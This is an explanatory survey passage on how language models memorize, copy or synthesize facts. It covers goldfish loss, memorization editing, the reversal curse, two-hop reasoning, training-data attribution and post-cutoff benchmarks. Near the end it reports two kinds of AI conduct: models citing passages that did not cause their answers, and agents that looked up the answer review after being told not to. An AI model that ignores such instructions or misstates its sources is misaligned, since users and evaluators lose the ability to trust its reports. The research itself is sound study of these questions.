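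They then continued training existing Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. To measure how well a model retained wording, they gave it the beginning of a document and checked whether it could produce the last 50 tokens exactly. To measure how well it retained facts, they used four-option multiple-choice questions.

Early in training, the models became better at predicting both the training documents and related documents that the team had held back. With further repetition, they began to recite the training documents and became worse at predicting the held-back ones. When fiction made up 50% or 100% of the mixture, the models began reciting without going through the early stage.

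The contrast was clearest with the fact sheets, which list the people, places and details of an event in plain outline form. A person would probably find them the easiest version to learn from. The models memorized them almost completely but improved less on the questions than with any other version. This agrees with the result on single biographies, but the format may not be the only cause, because training included only about 66 fact sheets and therefore repeated each one far more often than the other documents.

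Kirchenbauer and colleagues also left some events out of training, and accuracy on questions about those events rose almost as much as on questions about the events included. Training on web text alone produced no such gain. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's invented events tend to be like, which would help them pick the most likely option, or the omitted events may have overlapped with those in training. In either case, comparing accuracy before and after training would exaggerate how many facts the models had learned. The small gap in accuracy between included and omitted events is a better estimate.

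### Goldfish loss

If a model can store wording without usable facts, it may also be able to store facts without the wording. One way to find out is to prevent verbatim storage during training. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, did this by changing the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Normally, a model practices predicting every token of a text from the tokens before it. With the goldfish loss, it skips a fixed share of them:

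$$\mathcal{L}_{goldfish} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $G_i$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that aren't skipped. The skipped tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model is never trained to predict them. When it later has to reproduce the passage, it must guess the token at each gap, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original.

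The effect grows quickly with length. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each memorized token right, it recites 256 tokens without error 77% of the time. If it skipped a third of the tokens in training and guesses each of those correctly 95% of the time, its chance of reciting all 256 correctly falls to about 1%.

If the gaps were in different places each time a passage recurred, the model would eventually learn the whole passage. Hans and colleagues therefore used the 13 preceding tokens to determine whether to skip each token.

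"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" tests whether language models memorize less text when the training loss skips some of the tokens. In the harshest test, Llama 2 7B was trained on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times over. It could recite 84 of the articles after ordinary training, but none when the loss skipped a quarter of the tokens. In a more realistic test, models with 1.1 billion parameters were trained on 20 billion tokens of text that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times. When the loss skipped a quarter or a third of the tokens, the models reproduced about as much of the passages as a control model that had never seen them.

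Later work reproduced the effect at larger scales. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared ordinary and goldfish training in models with up to 8 billion parameters. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8B model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for overlap with most test passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), goldfish training reduced recitation in models with 70 and 405 billion parameters to about the level for text outside the experiment. Recitation still rose slightly in the 405B model, which had probably already memorized some of the skipped tokens during its original training.

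There is much less evidence on whether the model retained the facts. Hans and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the Llama model's continuations were to the original articles. The goldfish model scored 75%, against 97% after ordinary training and 5% for a model that had not trained on the articles. They conclude that the model kept much of the content and could paraphrase it. But a continuation can be similar in meaning to an article and still have the wrong dates, and the team did not ask the model questions about the articles.

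The results on general benchmarks don't settle the matter either. Hans and colleagues found no systematic difference between goldfish and ordinary training, but the control model, which was trained without the Wikipedia passages, did about as well on most of these tests, so they can't show how many facts a model kept from the passages. The exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which adding the Wikipedia text helped goldfish and ordinary models equally. But BoolQ normally comes with a passage for each question, so it mainly tests reading. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, goldfish models again matched or beat ordinary ones on benchmarks. The method therefore does not appear to damage reasoning, though neither study tested reasoning in much detail.

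Judging by its design, goldfish loss is most likely to harm facts that the training text states in only one way. Suppose "Ilse Marwick was born in Torvik" is the only statement of her birthplace in the training text, and "Torvik" is a single token. If the model skips a quarter of tokens, there is a 25% chance that it never practices producing the answer, however often the sentence recurs. With five different wordings, the chance that it skips "Torvik" in all of them is about 0.1%. Goldfish loss should therefore do little harm to facts that the training text states in several ways, which are also the facts that ordinary training makes easiest to use.

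### Editing out memorization

Researchers can also remove memorized text from a model after training. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights responsible for the memorization by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction.

Curvature is high for a single memorized passage, because a small change to the right weights keeps the model from reciting it correctly. But each passage depends on different directions, so when Merullo and colleagues averaged curvature over many texts, it was low for directions that only a few passages used and high for those that most texts relied on. They split the weights in three layers of OLMo 2 7B into components, ranked the components by average curvature, and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. The remaining components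 accounted for 60% of the total curvature.

The table compares this edit with Balanced Subnet, an earlier method that switches off weights to suppress a given list of memorized passages. Both did similar general damage, measured by how well the model predicted ordinary text.

| Test | Original model (%) | Curvature edit (%) | Balanced Subnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
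| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA, with a source supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |

The curvature edit removed nearly all recitation, but it also reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on TriviaQA and a quarter on PopQA. Accuracy fell much less when the model had a source to read. Performance on logic puzzles stayed about the same or improved slightly. The largest losses were on the rarest facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed.

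The lost quarter of PopQA is not necessarily the share of answers that the model had copied, because deleting a low-curvature component can remove a genuine skill along with memorized text. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote exactly the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell whether the model had memorized sums of this kind or the edit destroyed a precise but rarely used mechanism for addition. The surviving answers do not all come from reasoning either, since a model cannot work out a country's largest city by reasoning alone.

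Experiments with the curvature edit and the goldfish loss both show that a model can lose nearly all of its ability to recite while keeping much of what it knows. The edit clearly damaged recall of facts, whereas the goldfish experiments found no such damage but hardly tested for it. Results from Balanced Subnet suggest that suppressing recitation does not inevitably cause this damage. Balanced Subnet cut recitation of training text almost as much as the edit did and lowered the TriviaQA score by only 1.4 points, although it left 60% of the quotations intact and often produced nonsense when given a memorized passage. Training a goldfish model on the biographies used by Allen-Zhu and Li and then asking it their questions would be a more direct test.

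### The reversal curse

All of these experiments test whether a model can repeat or restate what it has read. Researchers have used the same approach to test whether a model can state a fact that appears in none of its training documents.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can reverse a fact it was trained on, which is the smallest step beyond the training text. The study fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", with 30 paraphrases of each. Each fact appeared in only one order, either name first or description first. For description-first facts, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description. For name-first facts, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time when given the name. When the question reversed the training order, accuracy fell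 to 0.1% and 0.0% respectively, and the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

Larger models, more paraphrases and extra examples of other facts in both orders did not help. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure was not one of logic. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

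The failure depends partly on how a model is trained. GPT-3 and Llama learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so their training covers going from the name to the description but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, so the models no longer had to infer the reverse direction. Their performance on reversed questions improved greatly.

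The models that Berglund and colleagues tested are several generations old. When a modern model can't go directly from a description to a name, it can write out likely names and check what it knows about each. This may help explain why written reasoning improved recall in the tests by Calderon and colleagues, which included reversed questions.

### Joining two separately learned facts

Joining two facts can produce a statement that no source contains, whereas reversing a fact adds no information. Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested this kind of joining with invented couples in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, revised 2025). One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The question is where Russ's spouse was born.

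They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of such facts in separate documents, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning, so the models could learn to combine facts. The test used the other 243 pairs.

The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They also answered most of the combined questions when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. The two models that Balesni and colleagues could check assigned the right answer about the same probability as an answer to a different question.

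A possible explanation is that a model passes information through its layers in one direction, so it must look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. But if storage order were the only problem, about half the pairs should have been in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the facts into the right order, and the models still failed. They suspect that a model learns to represent "Hay" one way when producing the name and another way when using it to look something up. Writing the name down would solve this, because the model then reads it back as ordinary input.

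The failure was specific to facts learned separately. Llama 3 answered some combined questions correctly without written reasoning when the two facts had been in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also had some success when only one of the facts was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained it on the invented fact that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language. The model could recall more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Had it always combined the facts it could recall, it would have answered roughly 64% of the questions correctly. It answered about 20% correctly, compared with almost none when both facts were invented and learned separately.

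That 20% is important evidence that a model can produce a new true statement in a single step, since nobody had ever written about the invented person's tastes. It also shows that artificial experiments can mislead. The first result alone would have suggested that models cannot join separately learned facts without writing out the intermediate steps, but replacing one invented fact with a real one overturned that conclusion.

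When multi-step tests on deployed models use real facts, some document may already contain the combined answer, so the model could be copying it. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that some of it followed the two steps while some led directly from the question to the answer.

The format of a test can determine its result. A model that must reply with a single name may fail to combine facts that it would combine in a paragraph. Writing at length gives it more chances to combine them, because each fact it writes becomes part of the text it continues from. An early mistake can carry over into later statements in the same way.

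### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

Two-hop questions depend on exactly two facts. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a harder kind of inference, in which thousands of training examples each contain a small clue and none contains the answer. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". The clues for City 50337 were consistent with Paris, but no example identified it as Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so the model could not just pick a nearby one.

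When asked which city each code stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also answer questions about the country and its typical food, which required it to infer the location and combine it with facts it had already learned.

In other experiments, GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs of 19 simple functions and could then write the definitions of most of them. It could also invert functions, a kind of reversal that was not possible with the invented celebrities. The researchers suggest that it used an ability to invert functions from its original training. In another task, models judged how biased a coin was from individual flips. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have pooled many examples. The researchers correctly classified 22 of 24 GPT-3.5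 models and all eight GPT-4 models by comparing the probabilities that the models gave to each bias.

Performance was much worse on harder problems. GPT-3.5 had trouble defining more complex functions. When each training example came from one of two unnamed functions, it identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted.

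GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when the examples were in the prompt instead of the training data, and it essentially failed the city task. By contrast, models handled reversed and two-hop facts better when those facts were in the prompt. However, the prompt held at most 200 examples, and the researchers did not let the model reason about them in writing, which might have helped considerably.

In both the city experiment and the Scala questions, the model connected a new name to something it had already learned well. In the city experiment, it had about 5,000 clues for each place, and all five answers were among the world's best-known cities. The surviving records of an obscure astronomer might provide a dozen clues, and they would not point to anyone the model had already learned about.

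## Tracing answers back to documents

In the experiments with invented facts, researchers knew which documents a model had learned each answer from because they had written those documents. For an ordinary answer, they have to start with the answer and look for its sources. Attribution methods attempt this in different ways. Some find documents that contain the answer's words, some estimate which documents made the model more likely to give the answer, and some look for documents that support the answer, whether or not the model used them.

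### Finding the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool of the same name finds an answer's exact words in the complete training text of an OLMo model. For the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B, that text has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool processes an answer in five steps.

1. It finds every run of tokens that occurs in the training text and is not part of a longer matching run. A match cannot continue past the end of a sentence or line, or start or stop partway through a word.
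2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives extra credit for rare words. The search query is the user's prompt plus the answer.

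The search is fast because the index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. The tool can find a phrase by halving this list about 40 times. The first three steps took 4.5 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens.

GPT-4o rated the results for 98 conversations and judged 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant. The other 37% were off topic or too general, even though they contained some of the answer's exact words.

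A match also doesn't show that the model copied. In one example, OLMo solved a problem from an American mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one of its calculations, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the training text. The model may have remembered that line or done the arithmetic. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

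Small changes in wording can hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming variables and other identifiers. In passages longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a 100-point ranking scale, although it did better on passages of seven tokens. Restating a fact in different words would probably cause the same problem.

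### Estimating influence

Influence is a matter of what the model would have done without a document. The direct test is to remove the document, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changes. That would take a separate training run for every document, so researchers use influence functions, a technique from statistics, to estimate the change from the trained model alone. For a document $z$ and an answer $q$, the basic formula is

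$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

$L$ is the loss, or prediction error. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how much a small change in each of the model's weights would change the loss on the document, and $\nabla L(q)$ does the same for the answer. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document also makes the answer more probable. $H$, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average loss over the whole training text. Its inverse reduces the effect of directions in which this average loss rises steeply, because moving the weights far in those directions would make the model worse at predicting the rest of the training text. A positive score means removing the document should make the answer less probable.

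Suppose a model had only two weights, with a gradient of (2, 1) for the document and (1, 2) for the answer. Without the Hessian, each weight would contribute 2, for a score of 4. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, the contributions become 2/4 = 0.5 and 2/0.5 = 4. The score is then 4.5, and nearly all of it comes from the second weight.

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, so it is too large to store or invert. The simplest approximation leaves the Hessian out and compares the gradients directly. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices.

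*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which compresses the gradients instead. TrackStar divides each component by its typical size, then uses random combinations of the components to reduce the whole gradient to 65,536 numbers. It estimates curvature from the correlations among these compressed gradients, in a way that gives less weight to features that all the test questions share, such as their sentence pattern. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length so that documents with unusually large gradients don't dominate the results. The compressed gradients for one training collection still filled 87 terabytes.

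The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training a language model before that point. It also handles documents one at a time. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may barely change the model, even if removing all 50 would erase the fact from it.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence it

Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the 365 million web passages of C4 and tested it on 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. For each fact, they retrieved ten passages with TrackStar, ten with BM25 and ten with Gecko, a search method that compares meanings. A separate model judged whether the passages stated the fact. To measure influence, the researchers gave the trained model one more training step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of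 the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten (%) | Average rise in the answer's probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5 | 2.11 |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more than twice as much. In a second test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

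The influence measure gives TrackStar an advantage, because it takes an extra training step on a passage, which moves the weights along that passage's gradient, and TrackStar chooses passages by their gradients. The step also comes after training has finished, when the model has little left to learn from another statement of a well-known fact. A passage from which the model learned the fact early in training could therefore score low.

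Many of the influential passages mentioned only part of the fact. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the passages TrackStar retrieved stated the fact, and another 40% or so matched at least part of one name. The model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the most influential passage was about another Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. The model may have guessed the city from the name.

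Another question was about a person's native language, and the top passage gave a birthplace, Amsterdam. The model could have inferred Dutch from this, which would be a simple form of synthesis. However, when the fact was that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage was an unrelated podcast announcement. If an influential passage doesn't state the answer, the model may therefore have inferred it or guessed, or the method may have made an error. The passages TrackStar chose stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer.

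### Influence on facts and on reasoning

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to compare factual recall with mathematical reasoning in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, both models calculated the slopes of lines. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one also solved linear equations.

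Ruis and colleagues sampled 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, from the training text because scoring all of it would have taken too much compute. For each question, they looked for the answer in the 500 documents most influential for that question. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 (%) | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 (%) |
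|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55 | 7.4 |
| 35B | 30 | 0 |

The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method instead. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on the others. This correlation was mostly absent between factual questions, and between control questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning. We would expect this pattern if the models had learned a procedure and applied it to new numbers.

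The percentages in the table are weaker evidence, because an answer can't rank in the top 500 if it isn't in the sample. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, found steps that had not reached the top 500. They found only three such steps for slopes and equations together, so the low rates for those two tasks may mean only that the answers were missing from the sample.

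A model could also answer wrongly even when an influential document contained the right answer. Ruis and colleagues chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in influential documents for 55% of the questions, or 22 of 40, so the model must have got at least two of those 22 wrong.

### Checking influence against known sources

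Researchers can check influence estimates in small models by retraining them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that named both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then looked at 261 facts that the first model knew and the second did not, assuming that the first model had learned them from the deleted sentences.

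Three influence methods, including TrackStar, largely failed to find those sentences. At best, 26% of the ten top-ranked sentences named both halves of the fact, or 35% on a different collection of texts. With a method closely related to EK-FAC, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model named only one half. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These ranked high because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a lot of weight to a single name in a short sentence.

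These figures may understate how well the methods work. For less common names, Sindlinger and colleagues had also deleted sentences that named only one half of the fact. Some of those sentences may have helped the models learn the fact, but they counted as errors when a method found them. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones.

*DataDignity* (2026) describes another way to create known sources. Models are trained further on FakeWiki, a set of invented encyclopedia articles, and then answer questions about them. For each answer, an attribution method must pick the source article from a collection that includes decoys. Each answer is a short phrase from a single article, so the test covers copied facts but not answers that combine facts from several articles.

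In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on factual attribution, selecting training data, and filtering toxic or biased text. No method was best at all three, and the results depended on how they set up each task.

### Removing passages from the prompt

When the source is in the prompt, researchers can remove it without retraining the model. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random combinations of sentences or passages and record how probable the model's original response is each time. They convert the probability $p$ to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, and fit a simple model to the results. For three passages, it is

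$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + w_3v_3$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ is present and 0 if it is not. The constant $b$ is the log-odds with no passages, and the weight $w_i$ is the passage's score.

Suppose the prompt contains the parish history that gives Marwick's date of birth, the yearbook that gives the date the observatory opened, and a rainfall record. The model writes that Marwick was 31 when the observatory opened. In this example, the rainfall record does not affect the probability of that answer.

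| Parish history | Yearbook | Probability of the response (%) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 95 | 2.94 |
| Present | Removed | 5 | −2.94 |
| Removed | Present | 5 | −2.94 |
| Removed | Removed | 5 | −2.94 |

If the researcher tries all eight combinations, a passage's best-fitting weight is the average log-odds with the passage minus the average without it. For the parish history, that is 0 − (−2.94) = 2.94. The yearbook also gets 2.94, and the rainfall record gets 0.

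Longer texts have too many combinations of sentences to try. But usually only a few sentences matter, so ContextCite uses a fitting method that sets most weights to zero, and it can work with a small sample of combinations. In one case, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models that answered questions and summarized news. Removing the sentences it ranked highest reduced the response's probability at least as much as removing those chosen by four other methods.

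ContextCite looks for the passages that caused a response, which may not be the ones that support it. A passage that the model misread can get a high score, and a passage that states the answer can get a low one if the model could have answered without it. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) built a test with 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from text used to train the model and three from text that was not. Neither ContextCite nor three similar methods could reliably tell the two kinds of passage apart.

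Trinh and colleagues consider it a failure when a passage gets a low score because the model learned its contents in training. The low score is correct by ContextCite's definition, since the response would have been much the same without the passage. But a reader who sees only the score can't tell whether the passage was irrelevant or repeated what the model had already learned.

### Citations added after the answer

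Many systems that retrieve documents have the model write its own citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that a model may answer from memory and then look for a passage that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. The resulting citation can be correct, in that the passage supports the statement, but they call it unfaithful because the passage did not cause the statement.

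To look for this behavior, they gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, five passages for each question and noted which phrases in its answer had citations. They then added one of those phrases to a passage that did not support it and ran the model again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57% if it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% if it had been cited for something else.

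Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. Planting the words in a relevant but uncited passage drew the citation to it for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added four words of its answer to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

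The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, 100% of records had a citation to the passage somewhere in the answer. With the planted words, 79% to 90% did, which would look like severe post-rationalization if there were no control to compare it with.

Both experiments show that models choose citations partly by matching words. The answers didn't necessarily come from memory, since Qwen could have read Ledger's name in the right article and then cited the wrong one.

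Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested directly whether models were answering from memory. They changed a number, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the supplied passages and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original number, the answer must have come from memory. This happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases they could classify, depending on the model. In the four largest models, at least 89% of these answers still included a citation.

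Qwen2.5-7B gave 4.6% of its answers from memory when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and this rose to 16.3% when they moved dates by more than a century. The test measures what a model does when its memory and its source disagree. When they agree, as they usually do, the model may rely on both.

Checking whether the passages support the claim did not reveal which answers came from memory. A standard automatic checker averaged 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Abbas and colleagues argue that such checks can't work because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with it. That may be true in ordinary use, but the edited passages in this test no longer contained the remembered number. The checker should have marked those answers as unsupported, so its failure is at least partly due to a weakness in the checker itself.

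ContextCite also scored 0.51 on the one model it was tested on. The most successful approach compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. However, this comparison mainly detects whether the model knows the number. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number unaided for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases.

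Looking inside the model has a similar limit. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal activity with and without a passage, and find signs of whether the model saw that passage in training. They say the method does not certify which source a particular answer used.

### Whether attribution can identify synthesis

*CiteEval* (2025) comes close to labelling synthesis. It sorts an answer's sentences into those that repeat the question, those that the retrieved passages support, those that follow only from earlier sentences in the answer, and those that come from the model's own knowledge. If an answer gives Marwick's date of birth and the observatory's opening date, then adds that she was 31 when it opened, the last sentence belongs in the third category. But if the answer starts with her age, the same sentence counts as supported by the passages,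 just as a copied sentence would. The labels also depend on what a sentence could have come from, not on how the model produced it.

ContextCite measures causes, but it can give the same scores for synthesis and for repetition. Suppose the parish history and the yearbook both give Marwick's year of birth, and the model writes that she was born in 1871. The probability of that statement is 95% if either passage is present and 5% if neither is. The average log-odds are 2.94 with the parish history and 0 without it, so its weight is 2.94, and so is the yearbook's. The claim about her age, which needed both passages, had the same scores.

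An evaluator could separate these two cases by looking at the effect of each individual removal. Removing one passage makes the claim about her age improbable, but the claim about her year of birth becomes improbable only when both are removed. The evaluator would also have to check that neither passage states her age outright.

The same ambiguity arises on a larger scale with training documents. A claim that draws a little on many documents might be synthesized rather than copied from a few, but it might also be a copied fact that appears in many places. Ruis and colleagues found that individual documents generally had less influence on reasoning than on facts. For the larger model, though, the most influential documents held a greater share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. They suggest that a model may have to be trained on a fact many times to memorize it. They also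 warn that the difference may be noise, since the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

Deleting every statement of a fact and retraining is a more direct test. Sindlinger and colleagues' first Wikipedia model learned about 660 of the facts they considered covered well enough to be learned, and the retrained model still learned about 400 of those. *Rewriting History* (2025) also reports that removing relevant documents makes a model less likely to learn a fact but does not always prevent it.

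The surviving answers could be inferences, guesses based on a name, or facts copied from sentences that the search missed. Deleting the premises as well would help distinguish these. If a model worked out Marwick's age from two dates, retraining it without one of them should prevent the inference, but would not affect a guess based on the usual age of observatory directors.

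## Tests designed to separate copying from synthesis

Attribution methods start with a finished answer and trace it back to its sources. An evaluator can also choose questions whose answers the model could not have copied. Researchers have built such tests in several ways, each of which blocks one route for copying but leaves others open. For example, a model can't answer a question about last month's news from memory, but it can still copy the answer from a search result.

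### Events and papers later than the training cutoff

Developers usually publish a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) contains 25 tasks built from biomedical studies that first appeared between July and September 2026, after the cutoffs of all eight models tested. Each study had analyzed public data, so an agent (a model that can search and run programs) could reach the same result independently. The agent receives a research question and the name of the data source, then has to download the data, write the analysis and report an estimate. Its literature search returns only records from before the cutoff.

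Suppose a study from August 2026 used a US health survey to estimate that night-shift workers have 1.4 times the usual odds of some illness, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 1.70. An agent would pass with any estimate in that interval. A model could also pass by guessing 1.3 without any data, so Li and colleagues ran every task again with no data or tools.

| Model | Passed without data (%) | Passed with data and tools (%) |
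|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 94.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7 | 81.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0 | 56.0 |

GPT-6 Astra passed half of the tasks without data, even though the team had tried to screen out findings that a related model, GPT-6 Sol, could predict from the question. Before that screening, GPT-6 Sol reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings in 2,131 new papers, yet it correctly predicted the direction and significance of 83% of those that reported an effect.

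The gains from data are more informative. Assuming that having data never turned a correct guess into a wrong answer, GPT-6 Astra passed about 89% of the tasks it could not guess, and Qwen3.8 27B passed about 42%. These figures are probably the closest available estimates of $p_{new}$, the accuracy of claims that a system did not copy, for current models working from raw records. They come from only 25 tasks, each with a well-formed question and a named data source. Passing also means agreeing with the published study, which may be wrong.

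A model with unrestricted search can simply find the answer online. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, measured how much this matters using Cochrane reviews, which collect the trials on a medical question and state what they show together. They turned 268 recent reviews into questions and compared each model's answer with the review's conclusions. The F1 score, from 0 to 1, combines the accuracy of the answer's claims with how much of the conclusion they cover. Models had open web access in some runs, while in others a filter removed the review, other pages that mentioned Cochrane, and search results published after the review.

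| Model | No tools | Open web | Filtered web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| o3-deep-research | | 0.508 | 0.337 |

All the systems in the main comparison scored lower with the filter, by 0.020 to 0.172, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost nearly all the benefit of searching. Some systems had looked up the review even when told not to. Some of the drop may have occurred because the filter removed evidence as well as answers. In a manual check, about 7% of what it removed was harmless.

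More recent models do better, with GPT-6.1 Sol scoring 0.411 on the filtered web, but they may also have memorized the reviews. The 268 reviews date from 2025, and OpenAI's other GPT-6 models have cutoffs in April and May 2026. Jung and colleagues found DeepSeek-V4-Pro fetching a review from a database using an identifier it had memorized. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues more generally that post-cutoff test sets are soon absorbed into training data, so evaluators have to keep replacing them.

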